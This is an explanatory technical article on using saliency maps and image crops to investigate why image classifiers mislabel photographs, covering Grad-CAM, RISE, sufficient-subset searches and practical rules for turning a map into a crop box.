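# Saliency-guided cropping as a debugging method for image classifier errors

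## What does it mean to debug a wrong label with a saliency map and a crop?

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "great white shark" or "killer whale". Saliency-guided cropping is a way to investigate its mistakes. A saliency map gives each part of an image a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output for a chosen class. An engineer uses the map to pick a region, runs the same classifier on that region alone or on the photograph with the region covered, and compares the new label with the old one. If the label changes, the region may be involved in the error, and the engineer can form a hypothesis about the cause.

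Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, examined one such mistake in unusual detail. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had assigned the label "killer whale" to a photograph of a great white shark with a seal and a boat. They computed a saliency map, which was brightest on the seal and the boat. (Most saliency maps score pixels by their effect on one class, but this one marks the pixels that most affect the ten internal filters they held responsible for the error.) To test whether the seal's resemblance to a killer whale had produced the label, they covered the seal and ran the network again. The probability of "killer whale" fell and that of "great white shark" rose, but the label stayed wrong. Covering all of the most salient areas changed it to "great white shark". Covering areas that were dark on the map, a person in one trial and a stretch of water in another,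 raised the probability of "killer whale" above its original value.

Many of the killer whale pictures in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train ResNet-50, contain man-made structures that resemble the boat. Levin and colleagues suggested that the network may therefore have learned to associate the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure with the killer whale label.

They masked regions rather than cropping to them. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016) used cropping in their version of the loop, in *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*. They classified a photograph, computed a map for the top-scoring class, cut out a square window centred on the map's peak, classified the window, and repeated this for a few rounds. In a picture of a boy writing in a book, the windows closed in on the hand with the pencil. The scheme depends on the fact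 that the map for a wrong label often covers the part of the picture that is informative about the right one, which matters for debugging too. On a test set of photographs of 40 human actions, they drew one window from the map of the true class, meaning the dataset's label, and another from the map of the highest-scoring other class. The area shared by the two windows averaged 0.638 of their combined area.

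But they aimed for higher accuracy and trained a separate classifier for each round of zooming. When they used one classifier throughout, the improvement shrank to 0.3%. Someone debugging a classifier has to use that same classifier throughout.

*Two out of Three (ToT)* (Lee and Vijayan, 2025) uses a second prediction to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. A separate segmentation model searches the photograph for objects of the predicted kind, and the classifier labels the box around each object found. If none of the new labels matches the original, the system treats the original as doubtful. This happened for roughly 6% of ordinary images, and accuracy on the rest went up. The method uses no saliency map, and the disagreement doesn't explain the error.

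### Scores, labels and the standard crop

A classifier computes a number for every class, the class score, written S_c for class c. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The sum runs over all classes k, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that P_c can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose only two classes matter, and "killer whale" scores 5 and "great white shark" 4. The softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If a mask lowers the killer whale's score to 3, the shark's probability rises to 73% even though its score is still 4. The label can therefore become correct because evidence for the wrong class was removed, without any new evidence for the true class.

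Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the true class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it has one of the five highest. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network with a top-1 error of 39.7% and a top-5 error of 17.7%, so the true class ranked second to fifth in more than half of the network's top-1 mistakes.

Both figures come from ImageNet, which also supplies most of the examples in this literature. *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification* (2017) describes the 2012 challenge edition as having 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Its labels can be wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined apparent model errors and found some where the model had correctly identified a different object in the picture, and others where a panel of reviewers judged the original label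 to be wrong. Levin and colleagues also found a photograph for which the network's label was better than the dataset's. Looking at the picture is therefore a useful step before searching for a fault in the model.

Most of the classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They slide small filters across the image, layer after layer. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns. Even the last convolutional layer keeps a coarse grid of positions, 14 by 14 in the network that Rosenfeld and Ullman used. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, 32 pixels wide in ViT-B/32, and combines information across them through attention, which weights the influence of each patch on every other. The two designs can reach the same accuracy. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured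 a top-1 accuracy of 75.75% on ImageNet for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, compared with 56.16% for AlexNet, from 2012.

The standard preprocessing for these measurements resizes the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the central 224×224 pixels. This removes about 23% of the area of a square photograph and about 43% of an ordinary 4:3 photograph. A crop test, which classifies a crop chosen with a saliency map and compares the result with the prediction for the full image, therefore compares two crops. Taesiri and colleagues show three photographs, two with ResNet-50 and one with ViT-B/32, that are mislabeled with the standard crop but labeled correctly with another framing. They chose the framings from a fixed set of sizes and positions, without a saliency map. The standard crop may also remove an object near the edge of a photograph before the network receives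 the image, in which case the error comes from the framing.

### Two meanings of saliency

In computer vision, "saliency" can mean what draws a person's eye, and software that crops photographs automatically has relied on this sense. It can also mean what a model's output depends on, which is the meaning that matters for debugging. Simonyan and colleagues described the task as ranking the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. This target class need not be the one the model predicted. For the shark photograph, an engineer could ask for the map of "killer whale" or of "great white shark".

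A saliency map is also specific to one classifier. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) illustrates this with a picture made of two identical copies side by side. If one classifier uses only the left half and another only the right, their maps will mark opposite halves, and both maps will be correct.

Confusing the two meanings can lower accuracy. When Rosenfeld and Ullman repeated their experiment with a generic measure of visual prominence in place of the classifier's own map, accuracy in the first round of zooming dropped from 74.47% to 62.31%. *Grad-CAM*, which introduced a popular kind of map, compared its maps for a model that answers questions about pictures with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, above chance but weak. A map that seems to mark the wrong place may accurately show that the model depends on the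 wrong place, which is what someone debugging the model hopes to find out.

### Sufficient and destroying regions

Accuracy alone cannot show what a classifier has learned. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. More test pictures from the same source would not expose this, because the polar bears in them would also appear with snow. Snow here is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a class in the training data but is not part of its definition. Dabkowski and Gal mention two ways to separate bear from snow: finding pictures that contain only one of them, or computing a saliency map for a picture that contains both. Cropping a photograph that contains both produces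 rough bear-only and snow-only pictures.

Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. More loosely, a region of any size is sufficient if the model predicts the target class from that region alone, and destroying if the model stops predicting that class once the region is removed. Cropping to a region tests whether it is sufficient, an idea Dabkowski and Gal used to build a score for saliency maps. Blotting the region out tests whether it is destroying. A classifier that depends entirely on snow would keep the label "polar bear" on a crop of snow and lose it on a crop of the bear. If a classifier keeps the label on both crops, each region is sufficient, and the classifier may well recognize a bear in a zoo.

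The sufficient region and the destroying region can differ greatly in size within one picture. In a photograph of several seals, Dabkowski and Gal found a tiny sufficient region containing part of one seal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier gave "seal" a probability above 90%. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover the evidence from all the seals, any of which could support the label. When a label instead depends on two parts together, the destroying region is the smaller one, because removing either part destroys the label and both are needed to produce it.

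If the classifier had needed both the seal and the boat to label the shark image "killer whale", covering the seal should have changed the label, but it did not. The label could still depend on a boat combined with a sea creature, but only if something else, perhaps the shark itself, can stand in for the seal. An obvious next test is to cover only the boat. Another is to crop the image to the seal and boat, because masking cannot show whether a region is sufficient to produce the label.

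Dabkowski and Gal warn that blurring, painting over, adding noise and cropping all introduce new evidence as well as removing it. For instance, a patch of flat green may count as evidence of "grass" and so raise the probability of "giraffe".

### Three claims of rising strength

At minimum, a crop test shows which label the model outputs for the cropped pixels, and anyone with the model can check this result. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026), a study of models that identify farm crops from satellite images, similarly says that tests that mask part of the input describe how a frozen model responds to altered inputs, but do not measure how much information the masked part holds for the task.

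A stronger claim is that the region explains why this image failed. One changed label is weak evidence for this, because a different alteration might also have changed the label. The evidence is better than usual in the shark case because Levin and colleagues also covered regions that the map did not mark, and the error got worse. They also masked the most salient pixels outside the labelled object in many misclassified photographs. On average, the probability of the true class rose and that of the wrong class fell, while masking the same number of random pixels outside the object had no statistically significant effect. This makes it less likely that the shark result was a coincidence, but it does not prove what caused the error in any single photograph.

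The strongest claim is that the model has learned to rely on some cue and will go wrong again where the cue appears. Evidence for this has to come from other images or from the training data. Levin and colleagues pasted the seal and boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, all of which ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. An increase of that size would change the label only where the two classes were already close.

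Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, had much less evidence. They took two small pictures of ships that the network VGG16 had labelled "plane" and whose saliency maps mostly highlighted the background. They blacked out boxes around the top 5% of salient pixels, except any on the ship, and VGG16 then labelled both pictures "ship". This fits their hypothesis that backgrounds cause ship-to-plane errors, but two demonstration pictures are very little evidence of how often that happens. They also found no significant difference in class scores between errors they blamed on backgrounds and errors they blamed on real resemblance between classes.

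Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and their maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network. The original network had generalised with 82% accuracy, and the retrained one reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

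## How does a saliency map locate the region behind a wrong prediction?

Saliency methods differ in how much access they need to the model. Input gradients and Grad-CAM use the network's internal calculations. Random masking and searches for a small sufficient region only run the model on altered copies of the image, so they also work when an engineer can query the model but can't access its internals. A gradient describes how a score would respond to a tiny change in the image, whereas masking measures how the score changes when large parts of the image are hidden. Cropping also removes large parts of the image, so a gradient is a less direct guide to its effect than masking is.

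### Input gradients

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model for which the map is obvious. If the score of class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values of an image I,

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

then the size of each weight in w_c shows how important its pixel is to the class. A deep network computes something far more complicated. Close to one particular image I₀, however, a weighted sum still approximates its score, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

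w = ∂S_c / ∂I, evaluated at I₀

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives during training, delivers all of these weights in a single backward pass. A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes as the saliency of pixel (i, j):

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

A high value in the saliency map means that a slight change to that pixel would change the class score a lot. The map shows only the magnitude of this effect, not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

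The gradient approximation holds only for small changes to the image. Suppose a seal's face has already raised the "seal" score as far as it can. Making the face slightly fainter barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero, but cutting the face out might make the classifier drop the label.

A saliency map that barely changes with the target class is also little help in separating the evidence for a wrong label from the evidence for the right one. Selvaraju and colleagues used guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, to compute maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The two maps were sharp and detailed but nearly identical.

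### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids this problem by working with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of feature maps, A¹, A² and so on. Each map is a small grid of numbers that shows where one learned feature occurs.

The method first computes the derivative of the class score, taken before the softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map. Averaging the derivatives over the Z cells of feature map k gives a single weight for that feature and class c:

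α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because cells with negative values are likely to belong to other classes in the picture. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object and located it less accurately.

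In the photograph of the cat and the dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covered only the cat, and the map for "boxer" covered only the dog. Both looked very similar to maps made by covering the image patch by patch, but took far less computation. Each cell of a 14×14 grid spans 16×16 pixels of a 224×224 image, so the map shows that the cat matters but is too coarse to single out its stripes. Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map brought out the stripes. An engineer may need that detail when a classifier confuses two breeds of cat.

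Averaging also gives each feature a single weight for the whole image, so if a feature supports the class in one place and counts against it in another, the two effects can cancel.

### Random masking

The patch-by-patch approach goes back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, in which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image to find out which ones mattered to the classifier. Covering one patch at a time can miss relevant regions. When any one of several seals can support the label, as in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph, no single patch appears important.

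Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid regions in random combinations instead. They define the saliency of a pixel λ as

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here M is a random mask with the value 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it goes dark, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and f is the model's confidence in the target class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. Nobody can run every possible mask, so RISE estimates the mean from N random ones:

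S(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[M] · N) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

In other words, it adds up the masks, weights each by the confidence it produced, and corrects for how often a pixel was visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues made masks by generating small random grids, enlarging them smoothly to the size of the image, and shifting each by a random amount. Masking pixels individually would allow 2 to the power of the pixel count possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can greatly change a network's output for no meaningful reason. The smooth enlargement also avoids sharp edges, which can themselves affect the output.

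RISE values are easy to misread because only the contrast within a map is informative. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.8 whenever the right half of a picture is visible and 0 otherwise, and each half is independently visible in 50% of the masks. The right half gets a saliency of 0.8. The left half gets 0.4 despite having no effect, because the right half is also visible in 50% of the masks that show the left.

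Two of the examples in the RISE paper are errors. ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" was brightest on a black sheep, and the map for "sheep" on the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain few black sheep, which one could check by counting them. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%, and the map for "person" showed that most of the evidence came from the bird on the left. (The two figures add up to more than 100%, so this network evidently scored each class separately instead of dividing one total among them.)

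When RISE uses softmax probabilities, its map for one class also depends on the scores of the other classes. In a photograph of a shark, the map for "killer whale" may be darker on the shark only because the shark raises the score for "shark". The map therefore mixes evidence for "killer whale" with evidence against "shark". Grad-CAM and Simonyan's gradient avoid this by using the raw class score.

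### Which class should the map explain?

A saliency map is computed for a target class, and the predicted class is the obvious target when the prediction is correct. When the prediction is wrong, the target can be either the predicted class or the true class, and the choice can change which object the map highlights.

A saliency map for the wrongly predicted class shows which parts of the image supported that prediction. An engineer can always compute this map because the wrong class is the model's output.

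A saliency map for the true class shows which parts of the image supported the correct label. Making one requires knowing the true label, so it suits a labelled test set better than a system in use. If the model predicts the true label when the image is cropped to this region, it can recognise the object, and something in the rest of the image or in its framing probably interfered. If no such crop produces the true label, the model may never have learned to recognise the object from that angle or at that size.

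The two maps often mark much of the same area, as Rosenfeld and Ullman found with their windows for the true class and its strongest rival. This is unsurprising, since a killer whale and a great white shark share a fin, a dark back and the sea. To find what tipped the balance, the natural target is the difference between the two scores:

D = S_wrong − S_true

The softmax formula gives P_wrong / P_true = exp(D), where D is the wrong class's score minus the true class's score. The scores of all other classes cancel out, so the wrong class ranks above the true class exactly when D is positive.

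Grad-CAM can use D, the wrong class's score minus the true class's score, directly as its target, because Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the target can be any output that has a derivative. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so each channel's weight for D is its weight for the wrong class minus its weight for the true class.

For example, suppose the last layer has two 2×2 feature maps. A¹ has the value 2 at the top left, A² has the value 3 at the bottom right, and all other values are zero. The weights of A¹ and A² are 0.1 and 0.6 for the wrong class, and 0.5 and 0.1 for the true class.

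| Target | Weights of A¹ and A² | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| True class | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Wrong minus true | −0.4 and 0.5 | −0.4 × 2 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

Each single-class map includes both corners, in different proportions. The difference map, wrong minus true, keeps only the bottom right, while true minus wrong would keep only the top left, with a value of 0.8. An engineer could cover the bottom right to see whether the error disappears, and crop to the top left to see whether the classifier predicts the true label.

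A difference map hides features that support both classes equally. If a third feature, the sea, has a weight of 0.4 for both classes, it disappears from the map even though both labels may depend on it, and a crop that leaves it out might produce a third label. A cell can also be bright because it lowers the score of the true class, without raising the score of the wrong one. Covering that cell would still help the true class, but the explanation of the error would be different. The weighted sums for each class, before ReLU removes their negative values, can distinguish the two cases.

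### Searching for a sufficient set of pixels

Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and RISE score every part of the image but don't determine how much of it to keep. Search methods do this by running the model repeatedly until they find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the same prediction.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set S of input features for which

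f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the model's confidence in its decision, x_S is the input with everything outside S masked, and τ is a threshold chosen in advance. In an image the features are pixels, and masking replaces them with their average value across the dataset.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the search works backwards from the full image. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then masks the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, recording the order, and then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. Stopping the first time the confidence fell below τ would be quicker, but it could miss a smaller subset because the confidence can recover as more pixels are masked. Masking any single pixel of the final subset takes the confidence below τ, though a smaller subset that the search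 never tested might still exist.

The procedure then masks this first subset and looks for another among the remaining pixels, repeating until the pixels left can no longer reach the threshold. Each subset it finds is sufficient alone. Masking all of them together takes the confidence below τ, so the whole collection acts as a destroying region for the confident prediction. Carter and colleagues showed that, for some idealised models, the search returns two separate subsets when either of two patterns is enough for the decision, and one subset containing both patterns when the decision needs both. The search could therefore help to show whether the seal or the boat in the shark photograph was enough for the "killer whale" prediction, or whether the classifier needed both.

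Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. They found that networks made confident predictions even with 95% of the pixels masked, which leaves about 51 pixels visible. ResNet18 networks labelled 95.2% of the full test images correctly and 94.8% of the masked ones, with slightly higher average confidence on the masked ones. When the visible 5% of pixels were chosen at random, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who labelled images masked by the original method averaged 19.2%, and only 68.2% with half of the pixels visible. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

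The high accuracy alone does not show that the network relies on those 51 pixels when it is given the whole picture, because the search picked the pixels that preserved the network's own prediction. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new ResNet18 networks on only the masked pictures. These networks reached 95.0% accuracy on masked test pictures, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the remaining pixels contain real regularities of the dataset. This is better evidence, but the first network's prediction determined which pixels remained, so their arrangement may have passed that prediction on to the new networks.

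Their ImageNet results are more relevant to debugging. Inception v3, another convolutional network, needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, the subset of pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. These look like spurious cues, though each subset is only one of several that could support the label. When Carter and colleagues changed the search algorithm on CIFAR-10, the typical position of the subsets changed. The subsets were also specific to one trained network, since a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly. On ImageNet, the search often discarded the most salient pixels first, so a saliency map and a sufficient subset can highlight different parts of the same image.

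A crop keeps neighbouring pixels together, so it cannot separate a pattern of scattered dots from the pixels around them, though it can easily contain such a pattern. If a model still outputs "seal" for a crop of a seal, the crop is sufficient for that prediction, but the model may be responding to a pattern that no person would associate with seals.

### Do errors need more pixels or fewer?

If wrong predictions depended on unusually small or unusually large sets of pixels, the size of the set could serve as a warning. Two studies found that wrong and correct predictions differed in set size, but they disagreed about which had the larger sets.

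Carter and colleagues (2020) reported that sufficient subsets on CIFAR-10 were larger for correct predictions than for errors at every confidence threshold they tried. The same held for a version of the dataset with added noise and blur. They took this as a sign that overinterpretation contributes to errors.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses a tool called ReX, which divides an image into four parts, masks them in every combination, and records which combinations keep the original label. It then divides the successful parts further and repeats the test. The pixels that appear most often in successful combinations get the most credit for the label. After 20 rounds from different random divisions, ReX ranks the pixels by credit and adds them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns. The resulting set of pixels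 is only approximately minimal, because finding the true minimum would take too much computation.

They ran ReX on 15 models of five types with 500 labelled ImageNet pictures. In every model, the average set was larger for errors than for correct predictions. ConvNeXt-V2 Large, a modern convolutional network, had the largest relative gap, with sets averaging 12.2% of the image for errors and 7.5% for correct predictions. Across all models, the increase averaged only 2.6 percentage points of image area. Each model was 80% to 90% accurate and so made only 50 to 100 errors, but the result is unlikely to be chance because all 15 models showed the same pattern.

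One of their pictures is labelled "grey fox" in the dataset, but the best model of each type called it a hyena. The pixel sets lay on the middle and rear of the body and left out the black-tipped tail that a person would use to identify the fox.

The two studies define sufficiency differently. For Carter and colleagues, a set is sufficient if the confidence stays above a fixed threshold, and they examine only pictures that reach the threshold when whole. For Kelly and colleagues, the label only has to remain in first place, however low the confidence. (Structured attention graphs, a related method, set the bar at a fraction of the model's original confidence.)

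The threshold's direct effect cannot explain the conflict, because it should make the subsets for errors larger. Errors tend to have lower confidence, so they can lose fewer pixels before falling below the threshold. Carter and colleagues still found smaller subsets for errors, so they rule out low confidence as the reason. The choice of pictures is a more likely explanation. A 99% threshold keeps only high-confidence errors, which may depend on a few pixels of a strong misleading cue. The ReX study included every error, and those with lower confidence may depend on weak evidence spread across the picture. Both results could then be right about different kinds of error.

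Nobody has shown this, though. The studies also differ in their search procedures, models, image sizes and number of classes (ten in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in ImageNet), and Kelly and colleagues do not cite the earlier result. A fair test would compute both kinds of set for the same errors of the same model. Until someone does that, set size is a poor warning sign for a single image. Kelly and colleagues propose it as an additional check after classification, but the typical size varies widely between classes. For Inception v3, Carter and colleagues measured averages from 1.1% of the image for a bearskin hat to 40% for an English foxhound, a range far larger than a difference of 2.6 points.

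### Searching for the true class in a misclassified image

ReX and sufficient input subsets, as these two studies used them, explain the label the model gave. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, which they revised in 2026, turned the search towards the true class. Their method, LIMA, divides a picture into regions, for instance 49 patches of similar colour, or the objects and parts found by Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. It then ranks the regions by adding one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases an objective for the set S chosen so far:

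F(S) = 20 s_cons + 5 s_colla + 0.05 s_conf + 0.01 s_eff

The first term measures how closely the model's internal representation of S alone matches the target class. The second rises when the image without S stops matching that class. The first term corresponds to sufficient regions and the second to destroying regions, and these two have the largest weights. The third and fourth terms have small weights and favour confident predictions and discourage near-duplicate regions, respectively. To save time, the search ranks the least useful regions from the bottom up while it ranks the most useful from the top down.

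Adding a region can lower the match with the target class as well as raise it, and this interference seems more common in errors. Chen and colleagues used a model called ImageBind to rank the regions of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 misclassified pictures. In the misclassified pictures, adding a region more often cut the model's response to the target class by over 0.5. In some of their examples, the first few regions produce the true label, but the wrong label returns as more regions are added. The regions that bring it back are good candidates for the next masking test.

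The main test on errors used 2,000 ImageNet pictures that CLIP ViT-L had misclassified. CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. Each method was given the true label and ranked the regions of the picture. Regions were then revealed in that order, up to 25% of the picture, and the score was the highest confidence in the true class reached along the way. The average score was 0.644 for LIMA with Segment Anything regions, 0.568 for LIMA with colour patches, and 0.271 for RISE.

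These figures are average confidences, not the share of pictures that ended up with the right label. The comparison favours LIMA because its search optimizes something very close to what the test measures. In an experiment with ImageBind and colour patches, removing the first term of the objective lowered the result from 0.535 to 0.082, while removing the second lowered it only to 0.503. Taking the best of many partial views can also raise the result by chance. LIMA is slower too. For ResNet-101, it needed 1,660 model runs and about 5 seconds per picture, compared with 500 runs and 0.8 seconds for RISE and less than a tenth of a second for an input gradient.

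Chen and colleagues interpret the regions "as model-level counterfactual evidence, not as formally identified causes". Elsewhere they write of pinpointing the causes of errors, which is more than the experiment supports. A correct label on a quarter of the picture shows that the model can recognize the true class from that part alone. But hiding the other three quarters removes the background, other objects and parts of the main object at once, so the new label does not show which of them caused the error.

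## How is the map turned into a crop, and how is the new prediction read?

Classifiers accept rectangular images, so before running a crop test an engineer has to turn the map's scores into a rectangle. The usual procedure is:

1. Compute the map for the chosen target class and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Keep the pixels whose value reaches a threshold τ.
3. Decide which connected regions of kept pixels to test: the largest one, a smaller one, or all of them together.
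4. Draw the tightest upright rectangle around the chosen pixels.
5. Widen the rectangle by a margin.
6. Convert its corners to the coordinates of the original photograph and cut it out of the full-resolution file.
7. Resize the cut-out to the classifier's input size.
8. Run the same classifier and record the label, the probabilities and the raw class scores.

Much of the evidence about these settings comes from weakly supervised object localization, which locates objects with classifiers trained only on image labels. Researchers in that field draw boxes from saliency maps in much the same way, but they judge a box by how well it matches one that a person drew around the object. In debugging, the box should contain whatever the model used, even if that is the background. A setting that locates objects well may therefore work poorly for a crop test.

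### Choosing the pixels

Maps from different methods and images have different ranges, so they have to be rescaled before a threshold is applied. Dividing by the maximum sets the highest value to 1. Min-max rescaling subtracts the minimum first, so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The choice matters for RISE. In the earlier example of a model that depends only on the right half of a picture, the map has a value of 0.8 on the right and 0.4 on the left. Dividing by the maximum gives the left half a value of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.2 keeps the whole picture. Min-max rescaling sets the left half to 0, so the same threshold keeps only the right half.

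There is no standard threshold. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, list localization methods that use 0.2 and 0.15, while Dabkowski and Gal used 0.5. The method in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* keeps every pixel at or above the map's average, so the threshold adapts to each image. On radar images, *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports satisfactory boxes at 45% of the map's maximum. Higher thresholds cut off part of the object, and 30% included too much background. The best threshold varied even among similar images.

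Choe and colleagues concluded that the ideal threshold depends heavily on the dataset and the network. The conference version of their study, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), also shows that some methods produce much flatter maps than others, so the same threshold can keep very different amounts of the image.

Tuning the threshold can make a method look better than it is. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) makes this point about researchers who choose the threshold using hand-drawn boxes, which would not be available in real use. Similarly, an engineer who tries thresholds until the true label appears is using that label to choose the crop. Fixing the threshold in advance is safer, as is testing several and reporting every result. Testing several also shows whether the new label depends on the exact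 size of the box.

Sometimes no threshold can separate an object from its background. In an example from Choe and colleagues, if water is a better sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, even a perfect map scores the water above the feet, so any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. This is a failure in localization, but a box that spreads over the water may be useful in debugging because it suggests that the model uses water as evidence of ducks.

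The kept pixels often form several separate regions. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* keeps only the largest, to focus on the dominant object. Choe and colleagues dropped that rule from their revised measure because it assumes that the object of interest is large. They draw a box around every region and count only the box that best matches the hand-drawn one. An engineer who has no hand-drawn box can test each region separately and then all of them together.

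A single box around several regions also includes whatever lies between them. In the shark photograph, a box around the seal and the boat would include the water between them.

### Margin, resolution and shape

Saliency maps tend to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so the tightest box may cut off the rest. Adding a margin restores the object's outline and some of its surroundings, but it can also bring back the cue that the box was meant to leave out. Like the threshold, the margin is worth varying slightly to see whether the label changes.

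Some margin may be necessary just to keep the whole box in view. If a square crop goes through the standard preprocessing again, it loses a sixteenth of its width at each edge. Widening the box beforehand by a fourteenth of its width on each side makes up for this loss, and resizing the crop directly to 224×224 avoids it.

Cutting from the original file changes how much detail the classifier receives. Take a photograph of 2000×1500 pixels. The standard preprocessing shrinks it by a factor of 1500/256, or about 5.86, and trims the edges. A box 56 pixels wide on the classifier's input therefore covers about 328 pixels of the original. To find the box in the original file, the engineer adds back the trimmed edge and multiplies by the shrinking factor:

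x_original = 5.86 × (x + 58.7) and y_original = 5.86 × (y + 16)

Here 58.7 and 16 are the pixels that the central crop removed on the left and at the top. A cut-out from the original shrinks from 328 to 224 pixels and contains detail that the classifier didn't receive the first time. A cut-out from the classifier's input has to grow from 56 to 224 pixels, so it is blurred and contains nothing new. Running both versions helps show whether the added detail changed the label.

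Resizing the crop can also distort the picture. Dabkowski and Gal stretch every crop to the required size regardless of its proportions, and report that this seems to work well in practice. But if a box twice as tall as it is wide is stretched to a square, the object looks twice as wide as it should. Extending the box to a square keeps the proportions but includes more of the surroundings, and padding it with a plain colour adds a border that was not in the photograph.

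### Two rules for drawing the box

Dabkowski and Gal draw the tightest rectangle that contains every pixel above the saliency threshold. A few high-saliency pixels in a far corner can stretch the box across most of the picture.

AttCrop uses no threshold. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, describe it as a way to enlarge the part of a picture that matters to a question put to a multimodal language model. Their map comes from the model's attention between the question and the image, so it has no target class, but the rule works on any map without negative values. It first divides the map by its total, so that the values Ã_ij in row i and column j add up to one. It then adds up each column and keeps a running total from left to right:

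p_x(j) = Σ_i Ã_ij

F_x(j) = p_x(1) + … + p_x(j)

The box runs from the column where F_x reaches (1 − ρ)/2 to the column where it reaches (1 + ρ)/2. The setting ρ, between 0 and 1, is the central share of the map's total that the rule keeps along each axis. With ρ = 0.8, the rule cuts off 10% of the total on the left and 10% on the right. It does the same with the rows, then enlarges the crop to the original input size.

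The rule trims both axes, so the box can contain less than the share ρ of the map's total saliency. With ρ = 0.8, it contains between 60% and 80%, depending on how much the parts trimmed from the columns and rows overlap.

AttCrop handles stray bright spots better. If a spot at the right edge holds 2% of the map's total, AttCrop trims it, whereas the tightest rectangle would stretch to include it. Faint values spread over a large area cause more trouble for AttCrop. In the RISE map with 0.4 on the left and 0.8 on the right, the left half holds a third of the total. With ρ = 0.8, the box starts 15% of the way across the picture and ends 7.5% short of the right edge, so it keeps most of the left half, which has no effect on the model. Subtracting the minimum first would put the box entirely in the right half.

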